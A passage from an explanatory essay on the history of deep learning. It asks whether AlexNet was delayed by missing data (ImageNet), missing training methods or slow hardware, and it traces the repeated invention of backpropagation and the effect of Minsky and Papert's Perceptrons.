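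Wissner-Gross also dated the two inputs by different rules. In five of the six cases he described the algorithm as a variant of an older one and counted from the older one, but he counted datasets from their latest release. For example, Watson's documents included Wikipedia, which began in 2001, yet he gave their age as one year because IBM had updated the collection in 2010. ImageNet, the dataset used for GoogLeNet, took its categories from the older WordNet dictionary. According to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, Christiane Fellbaum had spent 20 years helping to build WordNet by 2007. If we count from WordNet, GoogLeNet's dataset was about 27 years old in 2014, slightly older than the convolutional network. The algorithm was new and the dataset four years old if we count from the latest version of each. Applying either rule to both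 inputs removes the contrast in this case.

The table has no column for hardware, which would often look recent too. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) describes computer chess as a victory for brute-force search on specialised hardware over programs built on chess knowledge. IBM designed new chess chips for the 1997 match, while the grandmaster games had been available for six years, so hardware is more likely to have been the constraint there. AlexNet's graphics cards and the contest images both came out in 2010, so the dates don't show which one was the constraint. Wissner-Gross mentioned hardware only in passing, as something researchers would optimise the old algorithms for.

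Finally, he counted only successes. Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures from the web, came out in 2008 and led to no comparable breakthrough. ImageNet also looked like a failure at first. According to Understanding AI, the 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing work, and the 2011 winner barely improved on that. Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too much for most algorithms. If the photographs had been the only missing input, the breakthrough should have come in 2010.

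Wissner-Gross also predicted that, given the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams or the Turing test within a few years. Language models have since passed many standardised exams, but they used the Transformer, a design published in 2017, and far more computation than any system of 2016. He was right that huge collections of text would matter, but probably wrong that the existing algorithms and hardware were enough.

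### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A fairer test would start with datasets instead of breakthroughs. It would list every large dataset released in a field, including those that led to no breakthrough, and check whether breakthroughs were more common in the three years after a release than at other times. It would also date all inputs by the same rule and record when the necessary computation became affordable.

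An experiment that trained old and new methods on both old and new data would be better still. If data was the missing input, the old methods should improve greatly on the new data. If methods were missing, the new methods should outperform the old ones even on the old data.

Published results exist for both the older methods and a neural network trained on the new data. On the test images of the 2010 ImageNet contest, the best entry that year had a top-5 error of 28.2%. By 2012 the best published result from the older methods was 25.7%, and the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues had an error of 17.0%. Two years with the new images reduced the older methods' error by 2.5 points, and switching to the network reduced it by another 8.7.

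The difference is larger on a harder task, sorting about nine million ImageNet photographs into some 10,000 categories. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, reported that the best of four standard methods named the right category for 6.4% of test images. By 2012 the best published figure had risen to 21.9%, and Krizhevsky and colleagues reached 32.6%. The dataset seems to have been the same throughout, so the fivefold gain came from methods and computation. The older methods already needed a lot of computation. One took about six years of processor time to learn all the categories, and a single round of experiments took weeks on a cluster of computers.

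There is less evidence about how new methods perform on old data. Most collections of labelled photographs before ImageNet had tens of thousands of images or fewer. Krizhevsky and colleagues considered overfitting the main problem on one of them, Caltech 101.

### Why a large network needs many images

A network overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the pattern they share. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten points, even random ones, but it then predicts an eleventh badly. Li and Deng showed in their talk that, in general, a network's error on the training images keeps falling as its capacity grows, while its error on new images falls and then rises. With more training images, the rise usually starts at a larger capacity, so larger networks become worthwhile.

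Counting information gives a rough idea of how short of data AlexNet was. Choosing one class out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, or ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The contest's labels therefore supplied

1.2 million images × 10 bits = 12 million bits

to set 60 million connection strengths, or 0.2 bits for each. Caltech 101 had 9,000 images in 101 categories, which comes to about 60,000 bits, or 0.001 bits for each of AlexNet's strengths. The digit network of 1989 had an easier time. Its 9,840 training images supplied about 33,000 bits for 2,578 strengths, nearly 13 bits each.

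By this measure, ImageNet brought AlexNet 200 times closer to having enough labels than Caltech 101 would have, but it still fell well short. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the labels were not enough to prevent considerable overfitting, so they used dropout and made more training images from the ones they had. The program cut a random 224-by-224-pixel square out of each 256-by-256 picture and sometimes flipped it left to right, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 possible versions of each picture. These versions overlap heavily, so they help far less than 2,048 new photographs would, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network. Small random changes to colour and brightness lowered the error on the network's single best guess by more than one percentage point.

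The convolutional design builds in the assumptions that a useful feature can appear anywhere in a picture and that neighbouring pixels belong together, so the network doesn't have to learn them from examples. Each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers holds at most 1% of the network's connection strengths, and the other three layers together hold at least 95%. The idea from the visual cortex therefore reduced the need for both data and computation, which may be why it was useful for small collections of digits decades before ImageNet.

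It can be reasonable for a network to have more connection strengths than labels. In *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton advised anyone with enough computing power to always work this way. He noted that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, which is 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. The comparison is loose, since a second of experience holds far more information than a label, but it shows why counting labels can't give a strict minimum for the size of a dataset.

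### How Li's team built ImageNet

Li had built Caltech 101 during her doctorate. She found pictures with Google's image search and spent a few months checking them herself. When she moved to Princeton in January 2007, she wanted a much bigger dataset. Understanding AI traces her ambition to the vision scientist Irving Biederman, who estimated that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of objects. The most popular object-recognition dataset of the time covered 20 kinds.

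Research on the brain also influenced what she chose to work on. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) recall findings that people can detect an animal within 20 milliseconds and that certain brain regions become active when people look at particular objects. These findings persuaded them that object recognition was a central problem. Neuroscience and psychology helped set the goal and the scale of the dataset, but building it depended on the web and cheap labour.

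Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took ImageNet's categories from WordNet, which groups words into sets of synonyms, one set per concept, and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog, a dog and a mammal. They aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 good pictures for each of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun concepts. They sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. Because search engines limit the number of results, the team also added words from broader categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate pictures per concept, but only about one search result in ten was correct, so people had to check them.

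Li worked out how long the checking would take. She assumed 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidates for each, three people to look at every picture, and a speed of two pictures a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

That is 19 years without sleep for one person, or about 83 years of ordinary full-time work. Li said that "no graduate students would want to do this project". Her team first tried using Princeton undergraduates, and then programs that pre-selected the pictures. They abandoned that second approach because a dataset chosen by algorithms could be no better than the best algorithms of the day.

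Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, solved the problem. Workers saw a definition and a set of pictures and marked the pictures that showed the object. Since workers made mistakes and disagreed, the team had several people vote on each picture, with more votes for harder concepts. For each concept, at least ten people voted on a small sample of pictures, and the team used their answers to estimate how likely a given set of votes was to be right. If two people said yes and nobody said no, the picture had a 97% chance of showing a cat, but only an 83% chance of showing a Burmese cat, so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes.

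Li dated her team's discovery of crowdsourcing to summer 2008. The team had no images in July 2008, three million by December and eleven million by April 2010. Li and Krishna say that the labelling ran from 2007 to 2009, but the 2010 slides are probably more reliable because they were made closer to the events. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

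Some of Li's colleagues doubted the project from the start. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her in 2007 that she had "taken this idea way too far" and advised her to grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. The 2009 conference accepted the paper only as a poster.

ImageNet's labels were less accurate than its team believed. In 2009, Deng and colleagues had independent people check 80 categories and found 99.7% of the pictures correct. Researchers at the Czech Technical University in Prague relabelled the contest's validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. The two figures cover different pictures and standards. The 2009 check asked whether the object was in the picture, while the Prague group also revised the class definitions, and a third of its images deserved more than one label. Even so, AlexNet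 and its successors learned from the imperfect labels, which suggests that an earlier, rougher dataset might have been good enough.

### Could somebody have built it in 1995?

Only the contest's 1.2 million training images mattered for AlexNet, and they would have taken far less work than Li's full plan. If one search result in ten is good, 1.2 million good pictures require 12 million candidates. If three people checked each candidate, at two pictures a second, the job would take 5,000 hours of work. Nobody could keep up that speed, but at a fifth of it the job would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work, and cost $250,000 at $10 an hour. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) points out that this is too much for the small group of annotators that usually made such datasets. A well-funded project could have paid for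 it.

The larger problem in 1995 was finding the pictures. There was no Google, and few people owned a digital camera. Li and Krishna date the explosive growth in digital images to the early 2000s. Without the web, a team would have had to scan prints from photo libraries and magazines. At one a minute, 1.2 million scans would take 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. Somebody would first have had to find more than a thousand varied pictures of each of a thousand kinds of object and get permission to use them. The work might have cost a few million dollars, a fraction of the price of ASCI Red. This rough estimate suggests that a team could have built ImageNet without the web, but for much more money.

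A sponsor would have paid for a dataset like ImageNet only if convinced that its size mattered, and in 1995 there was little reason to think so. Even a convinced sponsor would have had to wait until about 1997 for a computer that could train AlexNet in a reasonable time. If ImageNet had been finished in 1995, universities would have had to wait over a decade to train a network of AlexNet's size on it. Older methods could have used the dataset in the meantime, though, and having it might have encouraged people to buy more computing power.

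By about 2005 the technical obstacles had mostly gone, because Google's image search was already a few years old and Amazon had just launched Mechanical Turk. ImageNet came out four years later, and building it took about two of those years, so disbelief, or simply the lack of anyone with Li's ambition, can account for about two years of the delay. The disbelief is also easy to exaggerate. Li recalls that a focus on data was "fairly contrarian" in the early 2000s, but the Tiny Images project was collecting images on an even larger scale, and by 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues could say that researchers widely recognised the shortcomings of small datasets. However, few people were willing to pay for both scale and careful labels. In Tiny Images, only 10 to 25% of the pictures in a typical category were clean, and all the pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels.

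A dataset like ImageNet would have achieved little on its own in 2007, because universities could not afford a training run of AlexNet's size until about 2009.

### Data and computation after 2012

The contest is a natural experiment because its training set stayed at about 1.2 million images while everything else changed. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained person's error on the same task is about 5%. The amount of data therefore did not limit progress from 2010 to 2017, at least until errors became too low for the scores to be informative. The last few points of improvement are harder to interpret because the 2026 relabelling suggests that many of the labels were wrong, and a network can score well by learning the labellers' habits.

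More data helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. Krizhevsky and colleagues first trained one network on the full 2011 ImageNet release, about 15 million images, and then adjusted it to the contest's classes. Its error was 16.6%, against 18.2% for a single network trained on the contest images alone. Twelve times as many images therefore cut the error by 1.6 points, and part of that may have come from an extra layer in the network trained on more images. Li and Deng quoted a 2017 study which found that performance on vision tasks rises linearly with orders of magnitude of training data, so going from one million to ten million images helps about as much as going from ten million to a hundred million.

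People now apply Wissner-Gross's argument to language models. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* attributes all four big breakthroughs to new sources of data. The argument has the same weakness as the 2016 table, because new data, new methods and larger computers arrived together, and a list of successes can't separate their effects.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the research institute Epoch AI tried to deal with this problem by comparing successive models within one family, such as the GPT, LLaMA or DeepSeek series, on the assumption that their training data would differ least. It concluded that DeepSeek, which was short of hardware, had used algorithms to match leading models with less computation. That is evidence that better methods can replace some computation, but the control for data is weak, since developers usually give each new generation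 more text as well as a new design. Training the old and new designs on identical text with identical computation would be a cleaner test.

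## Were the missing training methods new ideas or products of faster machines?

AlexNet may have been delayed partly by a lack of ideas. Two of Hinton's four reasons, bad starting values and the wrong non-linearity, were mistakes in method. Both weaken the error signals that backpropagation carries down through the layers, and the weakening compounds with depth.

### How error signals fade

Backpropagation works out a signal for each unit, which measures how much the final error would change if the unit's input changed slightly. Fleuret, in *Parameter initialization*, a set of lecture slides, gives a formula for the step from one layer to the layer below. For a single unit it amounts to

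signal = slope × sum of (connection strength × signal at the unit above)

where the sum runs over all the units that this one feeds. The slope is how steeply the unit's output rises with its input. The usual unit in the 1980s was the sigmoid,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

whose output climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), which is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A sigmoid unit therefore passes on at most a quarter of the signal. AlexNet had seven hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output. Seven layers of sigmoid units would leave at most

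(1/4)⁷ = 1/16,384 ≈ 0.00006

of the signal for the lowest connections, before counting the effect of the connection strengths. Strengths of about 4 could cancel the loss, but strong connections also produce large inputs, and at an input of 5 the sigmoid's slope is only 0.007. Engineers call a unit in that flat region saturated.

A rectified unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, or y = max(0, x). An active unit has a slope of 1, so it passes on the whole signal no matter how many layers the network has, while an inactive unit passes on nothing.

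The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, was an older improvement. It has the same S shape as the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1, and its slope at zero is 1. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) compared the two. In one task, networks sorted artificial pictures of one or two shapes into nine classes. In the sigmoid networks, the outputs of the last hidden layer soon fell to about 0. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the lower layers compute nothing useful at first, so training reduces their influence by pushing these outputs towards 0. An output of 0 is at the steepest point of the tanh but at a flat end of the sigmoid, where learning nearly stops. A sigmoid network with four hidden layers slowly recovered, but one with five never did. It misclassified 82.6% of the test pictures, compared with 89% for guessing and 27.2% for the same network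 with tanh units.

### Four remedies and their dates

The rectified unit is the oldest remedy. In *2011*, an account of his own laboratory's work, Schmidhuber (2021) traces it to a 1969 paper by Fukushima, published eleven years before the neocognitron. Researchers revived it between 2009 and 2011. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) found that it worked as well as tanh or better, and argued that it was a closer model of real neurons.

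Careful starting values came next in the revival, from Glorot and Bengio in 2010. Suppose that each layer has n units and that the random starting strengths have variance V, the usual measure of spread. Near the start of training, each layer then multiplies the variance of the signal by nV, so the signal keeps its size if nV = 1. The common habit was to draw strengths evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives nV = 1/3. Over five layers the variance shrinks 243-fold, and the typical size of a signal about 16-fold. Glorot and Bengio replaced the limits with

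±√6 / √(number of units below + number of units above)

For layers of equal size, the new method simply multiplies the old starting strengths by √3, or about 1.7. It lowered the error of the five-layer tanh network on the shapes from 27.2% to 15.6%. The benefit was much smaller on real pictures. The error fell from 55.9% to 52.9% on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and from 70.6% to 68.6% on shrunken grey ImageNet pictures.

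Layer-by-layer pre-training dates from 2006, when Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train a deep network without labels, one layer at a time. Once the lowest layer has learned to model the structure of the input, the program freezes it and trains the next layer on its outputs. Backpropagation then only adjusts feature detectors that already work. According to Hinton's 2015 slides, a speech network pre-trained this way misidentified 23.0% of speech sounds, against 24.4% for the best earlier system, which averaged several models.

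Pre-training turned out to be unnecessary when labelled data was plentiful. When Glorot and Bengio wrote in 2010, the evidence still suggested that its advantage persisted however many examples a network saw. A year later, Glorot and colleagues found that rectified networks performed best without it on tasks with large labelled datasets. Hinton, in *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, likewise saw a role for pre-training only when labels are few compared with connections. Its lasting effect may have been on researchers' interest in neural networks, which LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, says the results of layer-by-layer learning had revived by 2007.

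Dropout, from 2012, deals with overfitting instead of fading signals. A layer of H units has 2ᴴ possible subsets of active units, each forming a slightly different network. Dropout trains a random sample of these networks, which share connection strengths. At test time the program keeps every unit on but halves the outgoing strengths, which approximates the networks' average answer. Schmidhuber regards dropout as a variant of a rule that Stephen Hanson published in 1990.

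These remedies are good evidence that ideas were missing. The rectified unit replaces an exponential with a comparison to zero, so it would have run faster on a 1989 workstation than the sigmoid did. The starting rule needs no extra computation. The underlying problem had also been diagnosed early, when Sepp Hochreiter analysed the fading of error signals in 1991. Only dropout and pre-training need extra computation, and for dropout the amount is modest.

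The dates also make the word "missing" less accurate. If Schmidhuber is right, two of the four remedies, or methods similar to them, had been published by 1990. LeCun's group was already scaling its network's starting connection strengths according to the number of inputs in 1989.

### Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how later methods would have affected an early network. He rebuilt the one in LeCun's first 1989 paper on postal digits, which had about 1,000 units and 9,760 independent connection strengths. Training it for 23 passes through the handwritten digits (167,693 presentations) had taken three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did the same in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster, without using its graphics processor.

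He could not copy the experiment exactly. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, to the old size of 16 by 16 points. He also had to guess some details that the paper left vague. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with the 102 that LeCun's group had reported. He then added later methods one after another, keeping each change.

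| Version of the network | Passes through the data | Mistakes on the test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Plus a measure of error designed for choosing between classes | 23 | 87 |
| Plus AdamW, which adapts the size of each step | 23 | 72 |
| Plus random shifts of the images by up to one point | 60 | 43 |
| Plus dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

The number of mistakes fell by about 60% with the same data, and the finished network took no longer to read a digit. Most of the gain depended on longer training. With 23 passes, the new methods removed ten mistakes, which could be partly chance in a test of this size. The other forty disappeared only when Karpathy trained for 60 and then 80 passes, which he estimated would have extended the original three days of training on the Sun to almost twelve. But training the 1989 version for longer barely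 helped, because it was already overfitting. The new ideas made the extra computation useful, and LeCun's group could have run a Sun for nine more days, so ideas were the limiting factor for this small task.

More data helped as well. Training the unimproved copy on 50,000 digits instead of the original 7,291 cut its mistakes from 82 to 54, and adding the later methods cut them to 24. However, Karpathy gave the unimproved copy 100 passes through the larger set, or five million presentations of a digit. That is about thirty times as many as in 1989 and would have taken about three months on the Sun.

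The rerun provides little evidence about fading signals, because the network had only four layers of connections and used tanh units. Karpathy found that switching to rectified units alone gained nothing substantial. The useful additions were image shifts and dropout, which both reduce overfitting. He judged each change by its effect on the test digits, which probably makes the final result look slightly better than it should.

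Recognizing digits is also much easier than recognizing photographs. Karpathy soon ran out of improvements, because many of the best later ideas help only in much larger networks. He concluded that someone who took today's methods back to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

### Plain networks on fast hardware

A Swiss group made the opposite case two years before AlexNet. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks trained by backpropagation really fail or "just need more training time." Their networks had two to nine hidden layers and up to 12 million connection strengths, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. They used no convolution, pre-training, rectified units or dropout. Before each pass through the 60,000 MNIST training digits, the program rotated, stretched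 and distorted every image, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice.

Cireşan and colleagues' best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35%. The previous records, 0.39% and 0.40%, belonged to convolutional networks, one of which used pre-training. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics card that ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so the same run without the card would have taken about six months. They estimated that processors of the late 1990s were at least another 20 times slower, so the run would have taken at least ten years then. They concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

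Their networks were less plain than they look, though. The researchers drew starting strengths from the range −0.05 to 0.05, almost the same as the ±0.055 that Glorot and Bengio's rule gives for two layers of 1,000 units. They also used a stretched version of tanh, with a slope of 1.14 at zero, from a 1998 paper by LeCun's group. Together these choices multiply the variance of the signal by about 1.09 per layer at the start of training, close to the ideal of 1. The common starting rule with ordinary tanh multiplies it by 0.33. Over nine layers of 1,000 units, the variance would roughly double with their choices but shrink almost 20,000-fold with the common rule. The network with nine such layers trained successfully, with an error of 0.44%.

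The experiment shows that networks could learn to recognize digits without pre-training, rectified units or dropout. It does not show that the sigmoid networks of 1986 merely needed faster machines. Every idea the group used was in print by 2003, when the method of elastically distorting images was published. From then until graphics cards became easy to program in 2007, the main obstacle to this particular result was computing time. Even so, someone could have demonstrated the principle earlier, because several of the networks got below 1% error in under two hours on the card, which would have taken about two months on a late-1990s processor.

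Convolutional networks suffered less from the training problem. Hinton wrote in his slides that by the 1990s most researchers had given up on backpropagation because it could not make good use of many layers, "except in 'time-delay' and convolutional nets". Fading signals can therefore explain the neglect of deep networks in general better than they can explain the 23-year gap between LeCun's digit network and AlexNet.

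In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), the same Swiss group trained convolutional networks on graphics cards and reached an error of 19.5% on CIFAR-10. Glorot and Bengio's best fully connected network had reached 52.9% on the same pictures. The training set-ups differed, but the 33-point gap is much larger than the 3 points Glorot and Bengio gained there from better starting values. According to Schmidhuber, who led the Swiss group, its convolutional network won four vision contests before AlexNet appeared, without rectified units or dropout. In 2011 it read traffic signs with an error of 0.56%, half that of the human participants. He concludes that rectified units and dropout helped but were not necessary, and that only speeding up known methods really mattered.

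Schmidhuber has an interest in this conclusion, since it gives his laboratory priority over Hinton's, but the early contest wins support him. They don't settle the question for ImageNet, where AlexNet needed dropout to limit overfitting. If the older units had needed six times as many steps, AlexNet's five or six days of training would have become about five weeks on the same cards, which is slow but possible. Training AlexNet with the methods of 1998 until it stopped improving would show how much the newer methods contributed, and would now take little compute.

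### The cost of finding a remedy

Even a simple method can take a lot of computing time to discover. Karpathy knew in 2022 which ideas had worked, and each trial took him minutes. A researcher in 1989 trying fifty variations on the same network, at three days each, would have needed five months on one Sun workstation, or over a year and a half with the longer training that the best ideas required.

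Deep networks took far more computation to study. Glorot and Bengio chose their settings after five million updates of ten pictures each. For a network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, one such run takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would have taken 68 years on the Sun workstation and twelve days even on the graphics card of 2005. They tried several types of unit, depths and learning rates on four datasets, so their study was practical only with the machines of the late 2000s.

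The discovery did not need experiments on that scale. The factor of 1/3 per layer follows from a few lines of algebra and does not depend on the network's width, so signals should fade in the same way in a narrow network. With 100 units per layer and a tenth as many updates, a run on the artificial shapes would have taken about ten weeks on the Sun, or under an hour at the peak speed of a Cray. Faster machines made the remedies much easier to find and to trust, but a determined group could probably have found the starting rule in the early 1990s. It is less clear what the group would have gained, since a deep network with millions of connections was still too slow to train on anything difficult. The 44-fold saving in computation between 2012 and 2019 shows how valuable better methods became once people could run many large experiments.

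LeCun's own history contains evidence for both answers. Among the reasons for the decline of neural networks in the mid-1990s, he lists slow computers, the cost of labelled data and poor software, but no missing training method. When he lists the reasons for their resurgence around 2013, improved methods come first.

### Did slow arithmetic delay backpropagation itself?

LeCun also argues that hardware delayed the invention on which all the others depend. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most neural networks used binary units, which add up their inputs and output one of two values, such as 0 or 1. If the inputs are also binary, the unit only has to add the strengths of the connections that are switched on, without multiplying. Multiplication then took a great deal of circuitry in hardware and computing time in software, so binary units were a sensible way to save both.

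Binary units don't work with backpropagation, however, because their output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the slope is zero and the error signal stops there. Gradient training needs smooth units, and LeCun thinks these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps per second. That is about two million FLOP per second, roughly three times what the Sun achieved on his digit network, so the date fits his account reasonably well. On this view, researchers went twenty years without the idea because they had no reason to look for it while their machines were too slow to use it.

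Later work shows that gradient training can do without costly multiplication. *Backpropagation without Multiplication* describes attempts in the early 1990s to restrict connection strengths to powers of two, so that a shift of binary digits replaces each multiplication and the hardware can be much smaller. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) trains networks whose strengths and outputs are both binary. The program keeps a precise decimal copy of each strength, in which small corrections can build up, but uses only its sign when it runs the network. Both methods start from backpropagation, though, so they cannot show that anyone working on a 1965 machine would have thought of it.

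The early history is more damaging to LeCun's argument. According to the online history *backstory of backpropagation*, Frank Rosenblatt's 1962 book on his perceptron already covered units with continuous outputs and proved a theorem about them, but he did not train them by following the slope of the error. Bernard Widrow did use slopes to train single units in the early 1960s, and he spent years trying to train two-layer networks, but he always kept the sharp threshold. He later said that nobody at the time knew about smooth units.

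Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation for networks with smooth units around 1971 and used it in his 1974 doctoral thesis to fit a model of political data. He chose it because it took less computing time than the standard statistical method, which was too slow. When he took the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, Minsky objected that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator". Werbos had recordings in which bursts of spikes varied smoothly in strength, but Minsky did not want to contradict the biologists. In this case, a simplified picture of the brain held back a learning method. LeCun also warns that inspiration from biology "can be a trap".

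Researchers therefore used binary units for at least two reasons, because multiplication was computationally demanding and because of a belief about neurons, and we can't tell from the surviving accounts which mattered more. Slow computers probably did more to keep backpropagation obscure than to prevent its invention. Minsky said in a 1991 interview that it typically needed 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. Werbos got the method to work on a small table of political data, but he had no computer powerful enough to show sceptics that it could learn to read.

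## Did researchers know the idea and reject it?

Werbos had a method for training layered networks in the early 1970s but couldn't persuade anyone to back it. According to the slow-uptake explanation, his experience was typical. The strongest argument for this explanation is that nearly every part of AlexNet was in print by 1990. The rectified unit dated from 1969, backpropagation from the 1970s, the neocognitron from 1980 and a relative of dropout from 1990. Governments were also spending heavily on AI and fast computers. On this view, the field lost decades because most of the people who handed out money and jobs had dismissed neural networks.

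The explanation that researchers knew the idea and rejected it groups together people in very different positions. Some had never heard of the idea, and some believed in it but had no machine or money to pursue it. Only those who knew the idea and doubted it rejected it. From the outside, researchers who believed in the idea but had no computer can be hard to tell apart from those who were waiting for computers to improve.

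### Inventing backpropagation again and again

Engineers, a numerical analyst and a political forecaster all worked out backpropagation, or something mathematically close to it, before neural-network researchers adopted it.

| Year | Who | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | Lev Pontryagin and other control theorists | Finding the best way to steer a system over time |
| 1969 | Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho | The same |
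| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Tracing how rounding errors build up in a calculation |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos | Fitting a model of political data |
| 1985 | David Parker in the United States, Yann LeCun in France | Training neural networks |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Training neural networks |

Linnainmaa's version is a clear case of researchers not knowing the idea. Schmidhuber, who regards it as the first publication of the modern method, lists it as a master's thesis in Finnish at the University of Helsinki, with computer code. A journal article followed in 1976, but it was about rounding errors, and few people interested in neural networks would have read it.

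Werbos, by contrast, told people about his method, according to his account in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based on interviews with many of those involved. In 1972 he wrote a 20-page paper on training a multilayer perceptron. A Harvard scientist told him that the method would work but was not important enough for a doctorate, and the thesis committee accepted it only after he applied it to political science. In 1981 he asked Charles Smith at MIT to fund work on neural networks. He recalls Smith saying that the idea was workable but that Werbos, then a civil servant, was the wrong person for it. Smith moved to a foundation and, according to Werbos, helped to finance Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart told Olazaran that he had never heard of Werbos until well after his own group had published.

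Werbos has an obvious interest in this story, but Minsky confirmed part of it. When Olazaran asked him about funding in the 1960s, Minsky brought up Werbos's idea himself and said he hadn't considered it practical. His former co-author Seymour Papert disagreed, writing in 1988 that the new demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease".

Some arithmetic shows how both could be right. A toy network with nine adjustable strengths is enough to learn whether two inputs differ. At six FLOP per strength and the 100,000 repetitions that Minsky mentioned, training takes 5.4 million FLOP, or nine minutes on a machine running at 10,000 FLOP per second. LeCun's digit network of 1989 needed about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which would have taken the same machine more than six months. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, had a peak speed of around three million FLOP per second. At a quarter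 of that speed, it would have matched LeCun's Sun workstation and finished in about three days. A network might therefore have learned to read digits around 1970 if a rich and convinced sponsor had paid for it and someone had supplied the design and the scanned digits.

Papert doubted that inventing backpropagation earlier would have mattered. He told Olazaran that "everybody knew hill-climbing", meaning improving a system by small steps, and that anyone who proposed to work on backpropagation in the 1960s or 1970s wouldn't have got much funding. Olazaran points out that the method can't have been that obvious, since Widrow and others missed it in the 1960s. In 1988, LeCun called backpropagation "little more than an extremely judicious application of the chain rule and gradient descent".

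So many people invented backpropagation that it is hard to argue the idea was beyond its time. But the dates also fit the readiness explanation. Werbos had found almost no audience for ten years, then three independent versions aimed at neural networks appeared in 1985 and 1986, just after workstations had become fast enough to try them.

### What Minsky and Papert's book did

Many histories blame that indifference on *Perceptrons*, the book that Minsky and Papert published in 1969. Its target was Rosenblatt's perceptron, which had a single layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert proved that such a network has severe trouble with some simple questions, such as whether a figure is all in one piece. The smallest example takes a few lines. Suppose that a unit should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If its connection strengths are w₁ and w₂, and their total must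 exceed a threshold θ, then the unit needs

0 ≤ θ,  w₁ > θ,  w₂ > θ  and  w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of strengths works. An extra layer solves the problem, with one unit that detects "at least one input" and another that detects "both" and cancels the first unit's output.

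Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover networks with several adjustable layers. For those, they offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they described checking that judgement as an important research problem. Olazaran calls this the weakest point of their argument. Yet many people took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. In 1981 Minsky said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those".

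Olazaran's chronology contradicts the boast. By 1969 Widrow's group had moved to signal processing for antennas and telephones. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had given up neural networks in 1966, when the money for its machine ran out, and turned to robots. Rosenblatt kept working on Tobermory, a machine meant to see, hear and speak, but he was already short of funds. His main backer, the Office of Naval Research, typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, was certain that well before the book came out, Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money because he wasn't promising practical results. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

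The book may have had influence before it was published, since many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. Even so, most of the researchers it supposedly drove out had already left.

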